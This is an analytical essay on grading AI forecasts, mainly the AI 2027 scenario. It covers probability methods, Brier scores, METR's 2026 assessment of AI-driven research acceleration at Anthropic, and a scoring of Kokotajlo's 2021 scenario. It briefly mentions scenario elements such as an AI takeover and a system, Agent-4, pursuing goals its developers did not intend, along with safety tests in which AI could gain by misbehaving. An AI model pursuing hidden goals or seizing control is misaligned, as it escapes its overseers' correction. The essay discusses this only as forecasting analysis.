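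When the steps in a forecast share a common cause, multiplying their average probabilities can greatly understate the chance that all of them happen. Suppose AI research is equally likely to be easy or hard, and a forecast needs five steps, each with a 95% chance if research is easy and 25% if it is hard. Each step then has an average chance of 60%, and multiplying the averages gives 0.6⁵, or about 8%. The correct answer is 0.5 × 0.95⁵ + 0.5 × 0.25⁵, or about 39%. After four successes, research is almost certainly easy, so the fifth step has about a 95% chance rather than 60%.

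In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiply probabilities more carefully than Marcus does. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They list ten steps, including new algorithms (60%), running costs below $25 an hour (16%), cheap and capable robots (60%) and no derailment by war (70%). The product of all ten probabilities is 0.4%.

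They raise this objection themselves, conceding that any framework with ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They reply that their steps are generic enough to cover different routes, and that they did condition on earlier success. For instance, they assume that a world on course for AGI builds chip factories much faster than today's, and is more likely to regulate AI or go to war over it. But small judgments still change the answer a lot. Their typical step (the geometric mean) is about 58%. If it were 80%, the same ten steps would give 11%, about 27 times as much. The answer also depends on which claim is being forecast. They include robots because their definition covers physical work, but an AI could automate AI research without robots.

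Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should use this method, which seems too strong, because one surprising election cannot show that it usually fails. He had attacked the blogger jefftk's estimate of the chances of reviving a frozen human body. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), jefftk replied that he had used conditional probabilities and had hoped for a favourable result. He admitted that it is hard to imagine the earlier steps as facts, and that this is a reason to trust such estimates less. But businesses routinely estimate sales by multiplying the share of customers who get through each stage, and he finds that this works much better than guessing the total.

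Sales estimates can draw on data from thousands of past customers. AI forecasters lack such data, but they can at least check their estimates for consistency. A forecaster who splits an 80% step into two equally likely steps should give each about 89%, since 0.89 × 0.89 is about 0.8. Giving each 70% would lower the probability of the whole step to 49%, even though the forecaster has only described it in more detail. Adding paths can cause the opposite error. A forecaster who lists ten mutually exclusive routes to disaster and gives each 8% has put the total probability of disaster at 80%, perhaps without believing it was that likely.

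### A grading procedure

Arguments about how likely a story was in advance can go on forever. Grading requires some decisions that people should make before they know the results:

1. Write down each high-level claim in a sentence that could be false.
2. List the steps that the claim depends on, and set the incidental details aside.
3. Decide what will count as true, by what date, and who will judge.
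4. Write down a plain baseline forecast, such as "the trend of the last three years continues" or "nothing changes".
5. Ask how likely the observed result was under the scenario's view, and how likely under a serious rival's.

The claim that automating AI research will make AI progress much faster depends on systems that can do the research, and on computing power and experiments not holding them back. It doesn't depend on a theft or on who is president. A grader might decide that the claim passes its first test if, by the end of 2028, an outside auditor confirms that a leading company's algorithms are improving at three times their 2024 rate. The baseline would be that they improve at the 2024 rate. Beating this baseline would show that the scenario contained some information, but not that its explanation was better than another that also predicted faster progress.

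The last step of the procedure uses a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one view divided by its probability under another. Suppose the forecasters gave the auditor's finding a 60% chance and their rivals gave it 15%. If it happens, the ratio is 60/15 = 4. A reader who started with 25% confidence in the scenario's view, or odds of 1 to 3, multiplies those odds by 4 and gets 4 to 3, or about 57%. If it doesn't happen, the ratio is 40/85, or about 0.47, and the reader's confidence falls to about 14%.

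The starting odds matter as much as the ratio. Someone who hears "four times as likely" and concludes that the view has an 80% chance of being right has ignored the starting odds. In *Lecture 8*, a set of statistics notes, Schramm calls this sort of mistake the base rate fallacy, which means giving specific information too much weight and losing sight of the bigger picture.

Graders can also count the same success many times. Ten correct predictions with a ratio of 2 each multiply to 1,024 only if they were independent under both views. If all ten came true because companies bought more chips than expected, they provide little more evidence than one correct prediction would. This is the same error as multiplying Marcus's longshots, but here it makes the scenario look better.

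The rivals should supply their own probabilities, because a scenario's supporters may not know what a rival view predicts. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which explains one such view, says it is hard to understand a worldview while committed to another. Kokotajlo suggests that two people each write a dated scenario, even a page long, and look for the point where the stories diverge. Lunt found *AI 2027* "way off" and took up the challenge in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, reasoning that claiming at Christmas 2027 to have been right wouldn't count without a prediction on record.

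### Scoring stated probabilities

When forecasters give probabilities, graders often use the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For each event, they take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. They then average over all N events:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

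The score rewards calibration, among other things. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 90% chance happen about 90% of the time. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent years collecting experts' political forecasts, said that things experts were 90% sure of happened about 70% of the time (*Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Knowledge at Wharton).

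Graders can't calculate the calibration of a story that gives no probabilities. Suppose a scenario describes ten events and four of them happen. If its author privately gave each a 40% chance, the author was well calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.24. If the author gave each a 90% chance, the score is 0.49, much worse than the 0.25 from giving every event a 50% chance. The text of the story is the same in both cases. Counting every sentence as a claim of certainty would be unfair to authors who knowingly filled in improbable details, but counting each as a mere possibility would make it impossible for them to be wrong. Graders can still score the probabilities in the supplements and compare the story's dates and figures with events.

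### The "almost right" defence

Separating a scenario's main claims from its details is risky because an author can relabel every failure as a detail. In their launch post, Kokotajlo and Lifland hoped that the story would "rhyme with reality". That hope is reasonable, but a generous reader can find a loose resemblance between almost any two stories about AI.

Tetlock (1998), in *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, found that experts whose conditional forecasts had failed tended to say that the predicted outcome had nearly occurred, especially if they valued simplicity and firm answers. The paper's subtitle, "I was not almost wrong but I was almost right", describes the double standard. CXO Advisory's summary of his later book also lists bad luck and being wrong only about timing among experts' defences.

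A detailed AI scenario's defenders can explain a missed date by saying that something unlikely caused the delay, and they can offer this defence before the date arrives. In April 2025, MIRI's commentary predicted that people would look back on *AI 2027* as too fast because some unlikely event had intervened. That is probably true, and saying so beforehand is much better than offering the explanation afterwards. But it would still excuse a delay of any length unless someone says how long is too long.

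Stated probability distributions solve part of this problem. If AGI does not arrive by the end of 2027, that would do little to show which of A and B, the two invented forecasters in the earlier table, was more accurate. But A gave only a 17% chance that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2032, and B gave 40%, so if it has not arrived by then, the evidence favours B by more than two to one. A could fairly claim in 2028 that only the timing was off, but that defence would be poor by 2033.

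If the theft, the 50-fold speed-up and the dates all turn out wrong, a supporter can still fall back on the vaguer claim that "AI became very important". Most rivals predicted that too, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the success is almost no evidence about which view was better. A fair grader can accept the vaguer claim as long as it earns the scenario almost no credit over its rivals.

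### Which claims separate two views of AI?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a good rival view for this purpose in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which brought great change, but gradually, and see it as a tool that people can and should keep under their control. They present their thesis as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. Only the prediction can be graded like a scenario forecast.

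Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published a joint statement with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in the magazine Asterisk in November. At a two-day workshop that July, members of both camps had looked for strong disagreements about the near term and, to their surprise, found none. The statement uses "strong AGI" for systems that can do virtually everything humans can, just as well but faster and more cheaply.

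| Claim | *AI 2027* authors | *AI as Normal Technology* authors | Does the result separate the views? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
| Current AI systems are not reliably aligned | Yes | Yes | No |
| Strong AGI will arrive before 2029 | Probably not, but only barely | No | Strongly if it arrives, weakly if it doesn't |
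| High benchmark scores are good evidence of ability at real work | For some benchmarks, yes | Often not | Yes |
| Fully automating AI research will make progress accelerate dramatically | Yes | No, outside bottlenecks will limit it | Yes |
| Humans will still outperform the best AI in many jobs 50 years from now | Unlikely, given their dates for strong AGI | Yes | Yes, but slowly |

AI mastering a benchmark, however impressive, therefore does very little to settle the disagreement between these two camps. Both also said they would not be that surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. "Not that surprised" is too vague to score, but it means that such a failure would not settle the disagreement either.

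The central dispute is about what happens when AI takes over AI research. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* side expects recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, within two to ten years. It thinks the resulting systems will make its rivals' arguments about the limits of AI irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI would need a feedback loop with the real world, which would limit the pace. The joint statement in Asterisk quotes them acknowledging that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved.

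Near-term grading can't settle part of the disagreement. Both sides agree that the results will not be normal at all if strong AGI is developed and deployed within the next decade, but they disagree about whether that will happen. In late 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave median dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively, so several uneventful years would be only moderate evidence against their view. Graders can sooner measure how well high benchmark scores translate into real work, and how much faster research goes as AI does more of it. The signatories said they were continuing to work together on such measures.

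### Forecasts that change their own results

A published forecast can affect whether it comes true. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton called one version of this a self-fulfilling prophecy. His example was a sound bank that collapses because its depositors believe a rumour that it will. A forecast can also prevent what it predicts, as when a flood warning leads a town to build a wall that keeps the water out.

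*AI 2027* could help bring about the outcome it predicts or help prevent it. Marcus thinks it speeds up the race it warns about by helping AI companies raise money and by feeding the fears of hawks in Washington and Beijing. Kokotajlo told Sun that he takes this concern seriously and that it keeps him up at night a bit. He worries that companies will use the scenario in pitches to investors or cite it to justify cutting corners. But he thinks they would find another excuse without it, and he hopes that wider awareness will lead people to slow down. The scenario may therefore look accurate partly because it sped up the race, or look wrong because it persuaded people to slow down.

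The solution is to grade the conditional forecast, meaning what the authors expected if people did not change course. Suppose they gave a disaster a 70% chance if the race continues and a 20% chance if governments slow it down, and gave the race a 60% chance of continuing. Their overall probability of disaster was 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20% = 50%. If governments do slow the race, a grader should leave the 70% forecast unscored because its condition was not met, but should still score the 20% forecast and the 60% forecast that the race would continue.

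This only works if the authors say beforehand what would count as slowing down, such as a legal limit on the size of training runs by a certain date. Otherwise they can say "our warning worked" whenever a disaster fails to happen, which is another version of "almost right". Even with a well-specified condition, the effect of a slowdown is hard to judge. Governments may slow AI down only after a frightening accident, so the worlds with a slowdown could have more dangerous systems to begin with. Predicting what will happen if governments act is therefore different from predicting what their action will cause, and the first is much easier to check because a grader sees only the one world that occurs.

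## How accurate has AI 2027 been so far?

Measurable AI progress through the end of 2025 ran at roughly two-thirds of the speed in *AI 2027*, by its authors' own estimate. In July 2026 they raised the figure to about three-quarters. In November they concluded that AI was speeding up AI research more than it did in the scenario at that date, and they returned their forecasts to 2027. These assessments cover only the early part of the scenario, since the theft of Agent-2, superintelligence and the two endings come in 2027 or later.

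### The grading of February 2026

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares 15 numerical predictions with the world at the end of 2025. It expresses the results as a pace-of-progress multiplier, which is real progress divided by the progress the scenario depicted. A multiplier of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast.

OpenAI's valuation, for example, has grown at about 33% of the pace AI 2027 depicted. It was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reach $500 billion in June, two months later. OpenAI's was $500 billion in October, six months after publication.

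The evaluation averaged the results within each category, such as compute, and then averaged the categories. Different versions of this calculation gave 58% to 66%, and the headline figure was roughly 65%. A note added in July 2026 put the pace nearer 75% based on newer data, but described that analysis as preliminary.

| Measure | In the scenario | In reality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% | Far behind |
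| 80% time horizon | A rising curve, which the authors first drew wrongly | Rising | 1.04 or 0.66, depending on the curve |
| Annualized revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) | Slightly ahead |
| Valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 (OpenAI) | Well behind |
| How much AI speeds up AI software research | Growth from the authors' early-2025 estimate | At the end of 2025, about where they had thought it was at the start | Behind |
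| Computing power | Rapid growth | Rapid growth, except perhaps in the largest training run | Mostly on pace |

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose 2.5 points by mid-2025, compared with the 13 points forecast in AI 2027. By the end of the year the best score was 81%, still below the scenario's forecast for that summer. A reader commented on the AI Futures Project's post that OpenAI now considers the benchmark contaminated, because models had seen some of the solutions in training, and considers some of its tests flawed. Contamination raises scores and flawed tests can lower them, so it isn't clear whether the forecast would have looked more accurate on a cleaner benchmark.

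The grade for research speed-up is low because AI 2027 overestimated how much AI was already helping when the scenario was written. METR then published a study in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools, and the scenario's authors lowered their estimate for early 2025. Their estimate for late 2025 is about the same as their original estimate for early 2025, so AI became considerably more helpful during the year but ended it roughly where the scenario began. Replying to a reader, the authors said this arguably makes the grade unfairly harsh. Both figures in the comparison are their own estimates, and they said they wished they had better ones.

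The compute estimate has a similar weakness. Their best guess is that no leading company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. They describe their uncertainty as extremely wide, since companies rarely disclose the size of their runs.

### From a pace to a date

AI 2027 places the progression from automated coding to superintelligence between about January and December 2027, which is 21 to 32 months after April 2025. If progress runs at 65% of the scenario's pace, dividing by 0.65 turns 21 months into 32 and 32 months into 49, which moves those dates to December 2027 and May 2029.

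| Pace | Where the figure comes from | Climb begins | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | The scenario as written | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 84% | Median of single predictions | May 2027 | June 2028 |
| 75% | Mean of single predictions, and the July 2026 note | August 2027 | November 2028 |
| 65% | The February headline | December 2027 | May 2029 |
| 58% | Lowest average of categories | April 2028 | November 2029 |

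The highest and lowest grades differ by 11 months at the start of the climb and 17 months at the end. Both gaps are small compared with the disagreement between people who expect superintelligence this decade and those who don't expect it for several more decades.

The calculation assumes that every part of the scenario's timeline stretches by the same factor. Lifland and Kokotajlo instead expected growth in training compute and research staff to slow. When they allowed for that, the climb moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

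Kokotajlo and Lifland also expected a pace below 1, since their medians were later than the scenario's dates. At 65% of the scenario's pace, events would arrive fairly close to Kokotajlo's original median of 2028 and well before Lifland's of 2031. Progress is behind the scenario's schedule, but saying it is behind their own forecasts would be misleading.

### How the graders' choices move the result

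Seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power. Weighting all 15 equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because compute was mostly on schedule and counts seven times. If those seven were exactly on pace, the other eight would average only about 53%. The authors preferred to average by category because most of their uncertainty is about what a given amount of compute can achieve, not how much there will be. That argument is reasonable, and it doesn't look self-serving, since averaging by category lowered their score.

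The time horizon forecast has two grades because the curve the authors published contained an error. METR's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI completes 80% of the time. Real progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the authors' April 2025 model, in which superhuman coding arrives in March 2027, and 0.66 times as fast as on the published curve. The authors also had to adjust for a new version of the measurement with more tasks (METR, 2026).

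I would be wrong to treat one of these as the true grade.

 The 0.66 grades what the public saw, and the 1.04 grades what the model implied.

The faulty graph had come up earlier, in a long critique that the pseudonymous blogger titotal published in June 2025. Titotal mainly criticized the shape of the curve. In one version of the model, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. Titotal argued that AI 2027 gave little justification for this, and that such a curve reaches an infinite horizon by a fixed date almost regardless of where it starts.

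Suppose the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Ten doublings then take about 33 months, 20 take about 44, and no number of doublings takes more than 50. An AI that starts with a time horizon a thousand times shorter needs about ten extra doublings. If it needs 20 instead of 10, it arrives only 11 months later, compared with 50 months later if every doubling took five months. A forecast built this way depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve and very little on how capable today's systems are.

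Lifland replied publicly, accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model, but maintained that superhuman coding could plausibly arrive soon. The authors have since replaced the model with a new one. They say the time-horizon grade would have been between 0.66 and 1.04 if they had used the new model in April 2025. Titotal's critique weakens the model as evidence for the 2027 forecast, but it can't show that the forecast is wrong, because a poorly supported curve may still prove roughly accurate.

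Grading the qualitative claims takes even more judgment. Lifland and Kokotajlo rated most of them as on pace. AI 2027 predicted that AI agents marketed as personal assistants would struggle to find wide use in 2025, and they did. It also predicted that coding agents would take instructions through the office chat programs Slack and Teams. Lifland and Kokotajlo did not find especially heavy use of this kind, but they judged the prediction correct in spirit because people were giving agents more autonomy.

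They did record some misses. The scenario put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its competitors, but they judged the real lead among top American companies to be zero to two months. One reader asked which company they thought was leading, and doubted that any was, since each is ahead in different areas. The same reader noted that the public now gets new models soon after the companies do, while in the scenario OpenBrain works for months with a model nobody else can use. The authors agreed and said they had forgotten to mention it.

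Another reader objected to the authors' verdict that bioweapon capabilities "seem on track". The authors had cited the stricter safety levels that OpenAI and Anthropic had adopted. These precautions are weak evidence that the danger has arrived, because Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out needing its stricter level, and the underlying studies mostly tested whether AI helps novices.

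### Checks by other people

In autumn 2025 an online assessment called the scenario remarkably close. It compared the scenario's predictions for that summer, 85% on SWE-bench Verified and 65% on OSWorld (a test of operating a computer), with Claude Sonnet 4.5's late-September scores of 82% and about 62%. Critics replied that the 82% came from letting the model make many attempts in parallel, and that the OSWorld score was for a revised version of the test. One critic calculated that SWE-bench scores had risen by two points a month instead of three. Days later another system reached 70% on the revised OSWorld, again with multiple attempts.

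The same benchmark can support a verdict of "three points short and a month late" or "far behind", depending on whether graders accept parallel attempts and when they check the scores. Lifland and Kokotajlo used 74.5%, the available score least favorable to the forecast.

An independent tracker covers more of the scenario, with 53 predictions. In April 2026 it listed 14 as confirmed, three as ahead of schedule, ten as on track, four as behind, 13 as emerging and nine as not yet testable. The first three groups make up 51%. Leaving out the emerging and untestable predictions would raise their share to 27 of 31, or 87%, on the same evidence. "On track" is also a judgment about a prediction that hasn't yet come true. The tracker's maintainer uses AI agents to gather evidence and takes the authors' own grading into account, so the tracker's agreement with the authors is only partly independent.

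The tracker's most useful finding is that most capability predictions were behind the scenario's schedule, while several security predictions were ahead of it. For example, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws on its own, an ability that the scenario gives to Agent-2 in early 2027. If the dangers arrive before the capabilities that were supposed to produce them, stretching every date by the same factor will put some of the dangers too late.

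The AI 2025 forecasting survey offers a rough way to test whether the scenario did better than people who forecast without a story, which none of these checks measures. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, respondents predicted 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, against the actual 81%, so like the scenario, they were too optimistic. They also predicted only about half of the AI companies' combined revenue. The scenario's revenue forecast was within about 10%, but it covered one company instead of several.

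On these two measures, AI 2027 did somewhat better on money than on coding. That is respectable, but it made its predictions for 2025 only months in advance, and most of them were similar to what other informed people expected. Success in 2025 is therefore weak evidence for the claims about 2027 that set the scenario apart.

### METR's measurement at Anthropic

One of those claims is that AI will greatly speed up AI research. Until late 2026, outsiders could only guess how much it had already done so. From 12 August to 29 October that year, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, let METR's staff examine internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute figures and internal surveys. The staff also interviewed about 15 key employees. METR reported its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

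The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the main conclusions of METR's staff. They thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Much of the public evidence for this comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025 that index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

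METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause of the current acceleration. It attributed most of it, perhaps 80%, to AI, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considers this share very uncertain. Other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. AI mostly helped human researchers and seldom contributed on its own.

Employees gave much higher numbers. In informal polls, those using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. For example, a programmer who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait just as long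 for an experiment to finish.

The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. But further automation could push the real figure higher. Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, for the Associated Press, that METR's staff disagreed among themselves.

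Outsiders can't resolve these doubts, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also said that much of that evidence had several plausible readings. The result depends partly on unreleased models, and Thezvi observes that someone who looks only at public ones could still argue that there was one jump, at Claude Mythos, and no lasting change of pace. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong evidence of acceleration across the industry in three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering). That supports the idea that progress has sped up since earlier years, but it doesn't show that AI was doing the research.

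Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. In his statement, printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also promised a report with the company's own analysis.

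Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, is less satisfied. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The difference between 1.97 and "not yet 2" is trivial as a measurement, but readers of the public version would have come away with a lower number.

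METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low. It adds that those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Back to 2027

Five days after METR's report, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) considered what the report meant for the scenario. It estimated that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate, and that the scenario doesn't reach this level until five months later.

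The 1.7 comes from METR's two central guesses, that the pace of progress has doubled and that AI accounts for 80% of the change on a multiplicative scale. Together they imply that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.74. This factor varies greatly across METR's wider range. If AI's share stays at 80%, the factor would be about 1.2 for a total acceleration of 1.3, and about 2.4 for a total of 3.

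The five-month lead needs a further conversion because the story's multipliers, such as 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027, count only algorithmic progress, while the 1.7 is for overall progress, some of which comes from added computing power. If, for illustration, algorithms and computing power each normally contribute half, algorithmic progress would have to run 2.4 times as fast to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast. That would put Anthropic roughly on the story's schedule instead of five months ahead. The authors have their own conversion method, but a lead of a few months is small compared with the uncertainty in METR's estimate.

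This lead is consistent with the 75% figure from July. The July figure averages many measures of AI progress, while the November figure covers only how much AI helps research, which was among the measures lagging in February.

This was unlikely under the authors' own model. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November 2026. The authors looked for the reason for the mismatch but could not reach strong conclusions.

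| When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | Median 2028 (Kokotajlo), 2031 (Lifland) |
| January 2026 | AGI | Median December 2030 (Kokotajlo) |
| February 2026 | Full automation of coding | Median 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2030s (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Full automation of coding | Median mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
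| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 (all the authors) |
| November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 (range across the authors) |

They use "superhuman AI researcher" to mean, roughly, a system so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best researchers and no AI. The rows in the table cover different milestones, so they don't form a single series, but the forecasts clearly moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. The November forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much, although the authors urge companies and governments to do so.

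Several methods led the forecasters to 2027. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste (its judgment about which experiments to run) in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027, and extending employees' reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. These methods draw heavily on data from one company over one unusual year, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

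The authors also kept only their model's simulated futures in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November 2026. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those futures is February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the median moved later. This method assumes METR's estimate is correct and relies on simulated futures that were very unlikely under the model.

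A reader who had trusted the model would have changed their view less than the authors did. To raise the probability from 4% to 50%, METR's report would have to be 24 times as likely if the 1.7 is right as if it is wrong. The report's range begins at 1.3, so it is probably not such strong evidence. But the authors had other reasons for changing their minds, and a model that fails this badly deserves less trust. Thezvi, who had already expected rapid acceleration, made only a minor change and argued that anyone who needed a major one had been mistaken before.

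### Which of the main claims have faced a test?

Early evidence, the best of it from METR, supports AI 2027's claim that coding agents would become useful and start to speed up AI research. Its stronger claim, that fully automating research will make progress accelerate dramatically, hasn't been tested, because people still direct the research at Anthropic. METR's staff saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, which is some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that outside limits will hold progress back. But the staff's understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and they weren't confident in the result.

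Evidence on the race is mixed. Competition among American companies is closer than in AI 2027, which should increase the pressure to cut corners. Yet in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. In the same weeks, METR found that Anthropic had doubled its pace. The companies' actions in response to this call will be a better test of the scenario's claim about the race than their statements.

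AI 2027 dates the theft of Agent-2 to February 2027, so nobody can mark that prediction wrong yet. The takeover comes later, and every serious view predicted that it wouldn't happen by November 2026, so its absence favours none of them. Graders will have to look at earlier steps, above all whether systems that do most of the research pursue the goals their developers intended. A clear failure would be easier to score than a success, because in the scenario OpenBrain uses Agent-4 to run its research before it knows whose goals the system is pursuing.

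## How accurate were earlier scenarios and long-range forecasts?

The best-known AI scenario of 2021 got about half of its gradable claims right, and several long-range technology forecasts that have been checked did no better. Forecasts about computing have a better record than forecasts about factories, politics or society. This difference matters for *AI 2027*, which covers all of these areas. But graders often disagree about the same prediction, and they tend to choose forecasts that are already famous.

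### What 2026 Looks Like, year by year

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021 for a workshop on stories about the future of AI. GPT-3, the most famous language model at the time, could continue a piece of text but was a poor assistant.

For 2022, he predicted that the leading companies would train models on images as well as text, and that people would pay to talk to chatbots that were fun but erratic. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. He also expected programmers to link many runs of a model into "bureaucracies", in which one part of a system passes work to another. Developers now build such systems routinely and call them agent frameworks or scaffolding.

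In the 2023 entry, the largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train and earn that back within about a year, while most of the products built on them don't work yet. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview with Kokotajlo for Asterisk, Collier (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's actual revenue was running at about $2 billion a year by the end of 2023, which few people had expected in 2021.

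The 2024 entry has more misses. Kokotajlo thought the hype would fade as chatbots ran out of new users, and it didn't. He thought new chip factories would ease the shortage, but the shortage got worse. He foresaw American export controls on chips but expected them in 2024, and the United States introduced them in late 2022. A passing reference to "Harris' election" also wrongly implies that Kamala Harris becomes president.

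In the story's 2025, developers stop competing to build bigger models and get better answers by letting models run for longer, which is a good description of what happened. AI also learns to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, as well as human experts. A system called Cicero had already managed this in 2022, though Kokotajlo notes that its human opponents didn't know they were playing against an AI. Safety researchers in the story set traps in which an AI could gain by misbehaving, then argue over what the confusing results mean. Collier thought this had happened a lot in the real 2025.

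In Kokotajlo's scenario, AI assistants finally work by 2026, hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots, and economic growth hasn't sped up. The internet has split into four territories, dominated by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin, each with its own censorship and AI-written propaganda. Kokotajlo told Collier that he was right about the assistants but too low on the number of users, saying the actual figure was in the billions. He said he was basically wrong about propaganda, though he thought its effect was very hard to measure.

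In the story, Kokotajlo expected companies to develop useful assistants by training language models on games, but they used problems in mathematics, coding and web research instead. He admitted that he hadn't worked out how much it would cost to have a model process video from games, or how little revenue it would bring. This error mattered little for predicting when useful assistants would arrive, but it would have mattered a great deal to a reader who invested in a games company.

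### Scoring the 2021 scenario

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) scored 35 claims from the first three years.

| Year | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong | Share fully right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| All three | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

The published totals for the two middle columns are 8 and 6, but the yearly figures add up to 9 and 7. The grader spent about an hour on the task, relied mostly on intuition, and revised several scores after showing them to Lifland, who later became Kokotajlo's co-author. The result is best treated as a quick estimate.

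Accuracy was lower for later years, which is normal, but the kind of claim also changed. The 2024 entry contains much more about politics and society, and the grader thought Kokotajlo had generally done better on technical claims.

The grader also rated each claim's difficulty, using a system from Arb Research, a forecasting consultancy. Each claim gets 0, 1 or 2 points for correctness and a difficulty rating from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend behind it). Multiplying the two gives a "smartness" score. The scenario averaged 1.43 for correctness and 3.37 for smartness. Dividing average smartness by average correctness gives an average difficulty, weighted by points earned, of about 2.4, which is between expert consensus (2) and speculative but on trend (3).

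The scenario therefore earned much of its credit for claims that well-informed people already found reasonable in 2021. Kokotajlo recalls that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic thought it seemed about right. This doesn't make it a poor forecast, since most of the public and many experts didn't expect these developments. Hindsight may also have lowered the difficulty scores, because predictions tend to look more obvious once they have come true.

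In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then listed exceptions, including the predictions about propaganda and the date of the export controls. Since 19 of 35 claims were fully right, it would be more accurate to say that Kokotajlo got about half right and did better on technology.

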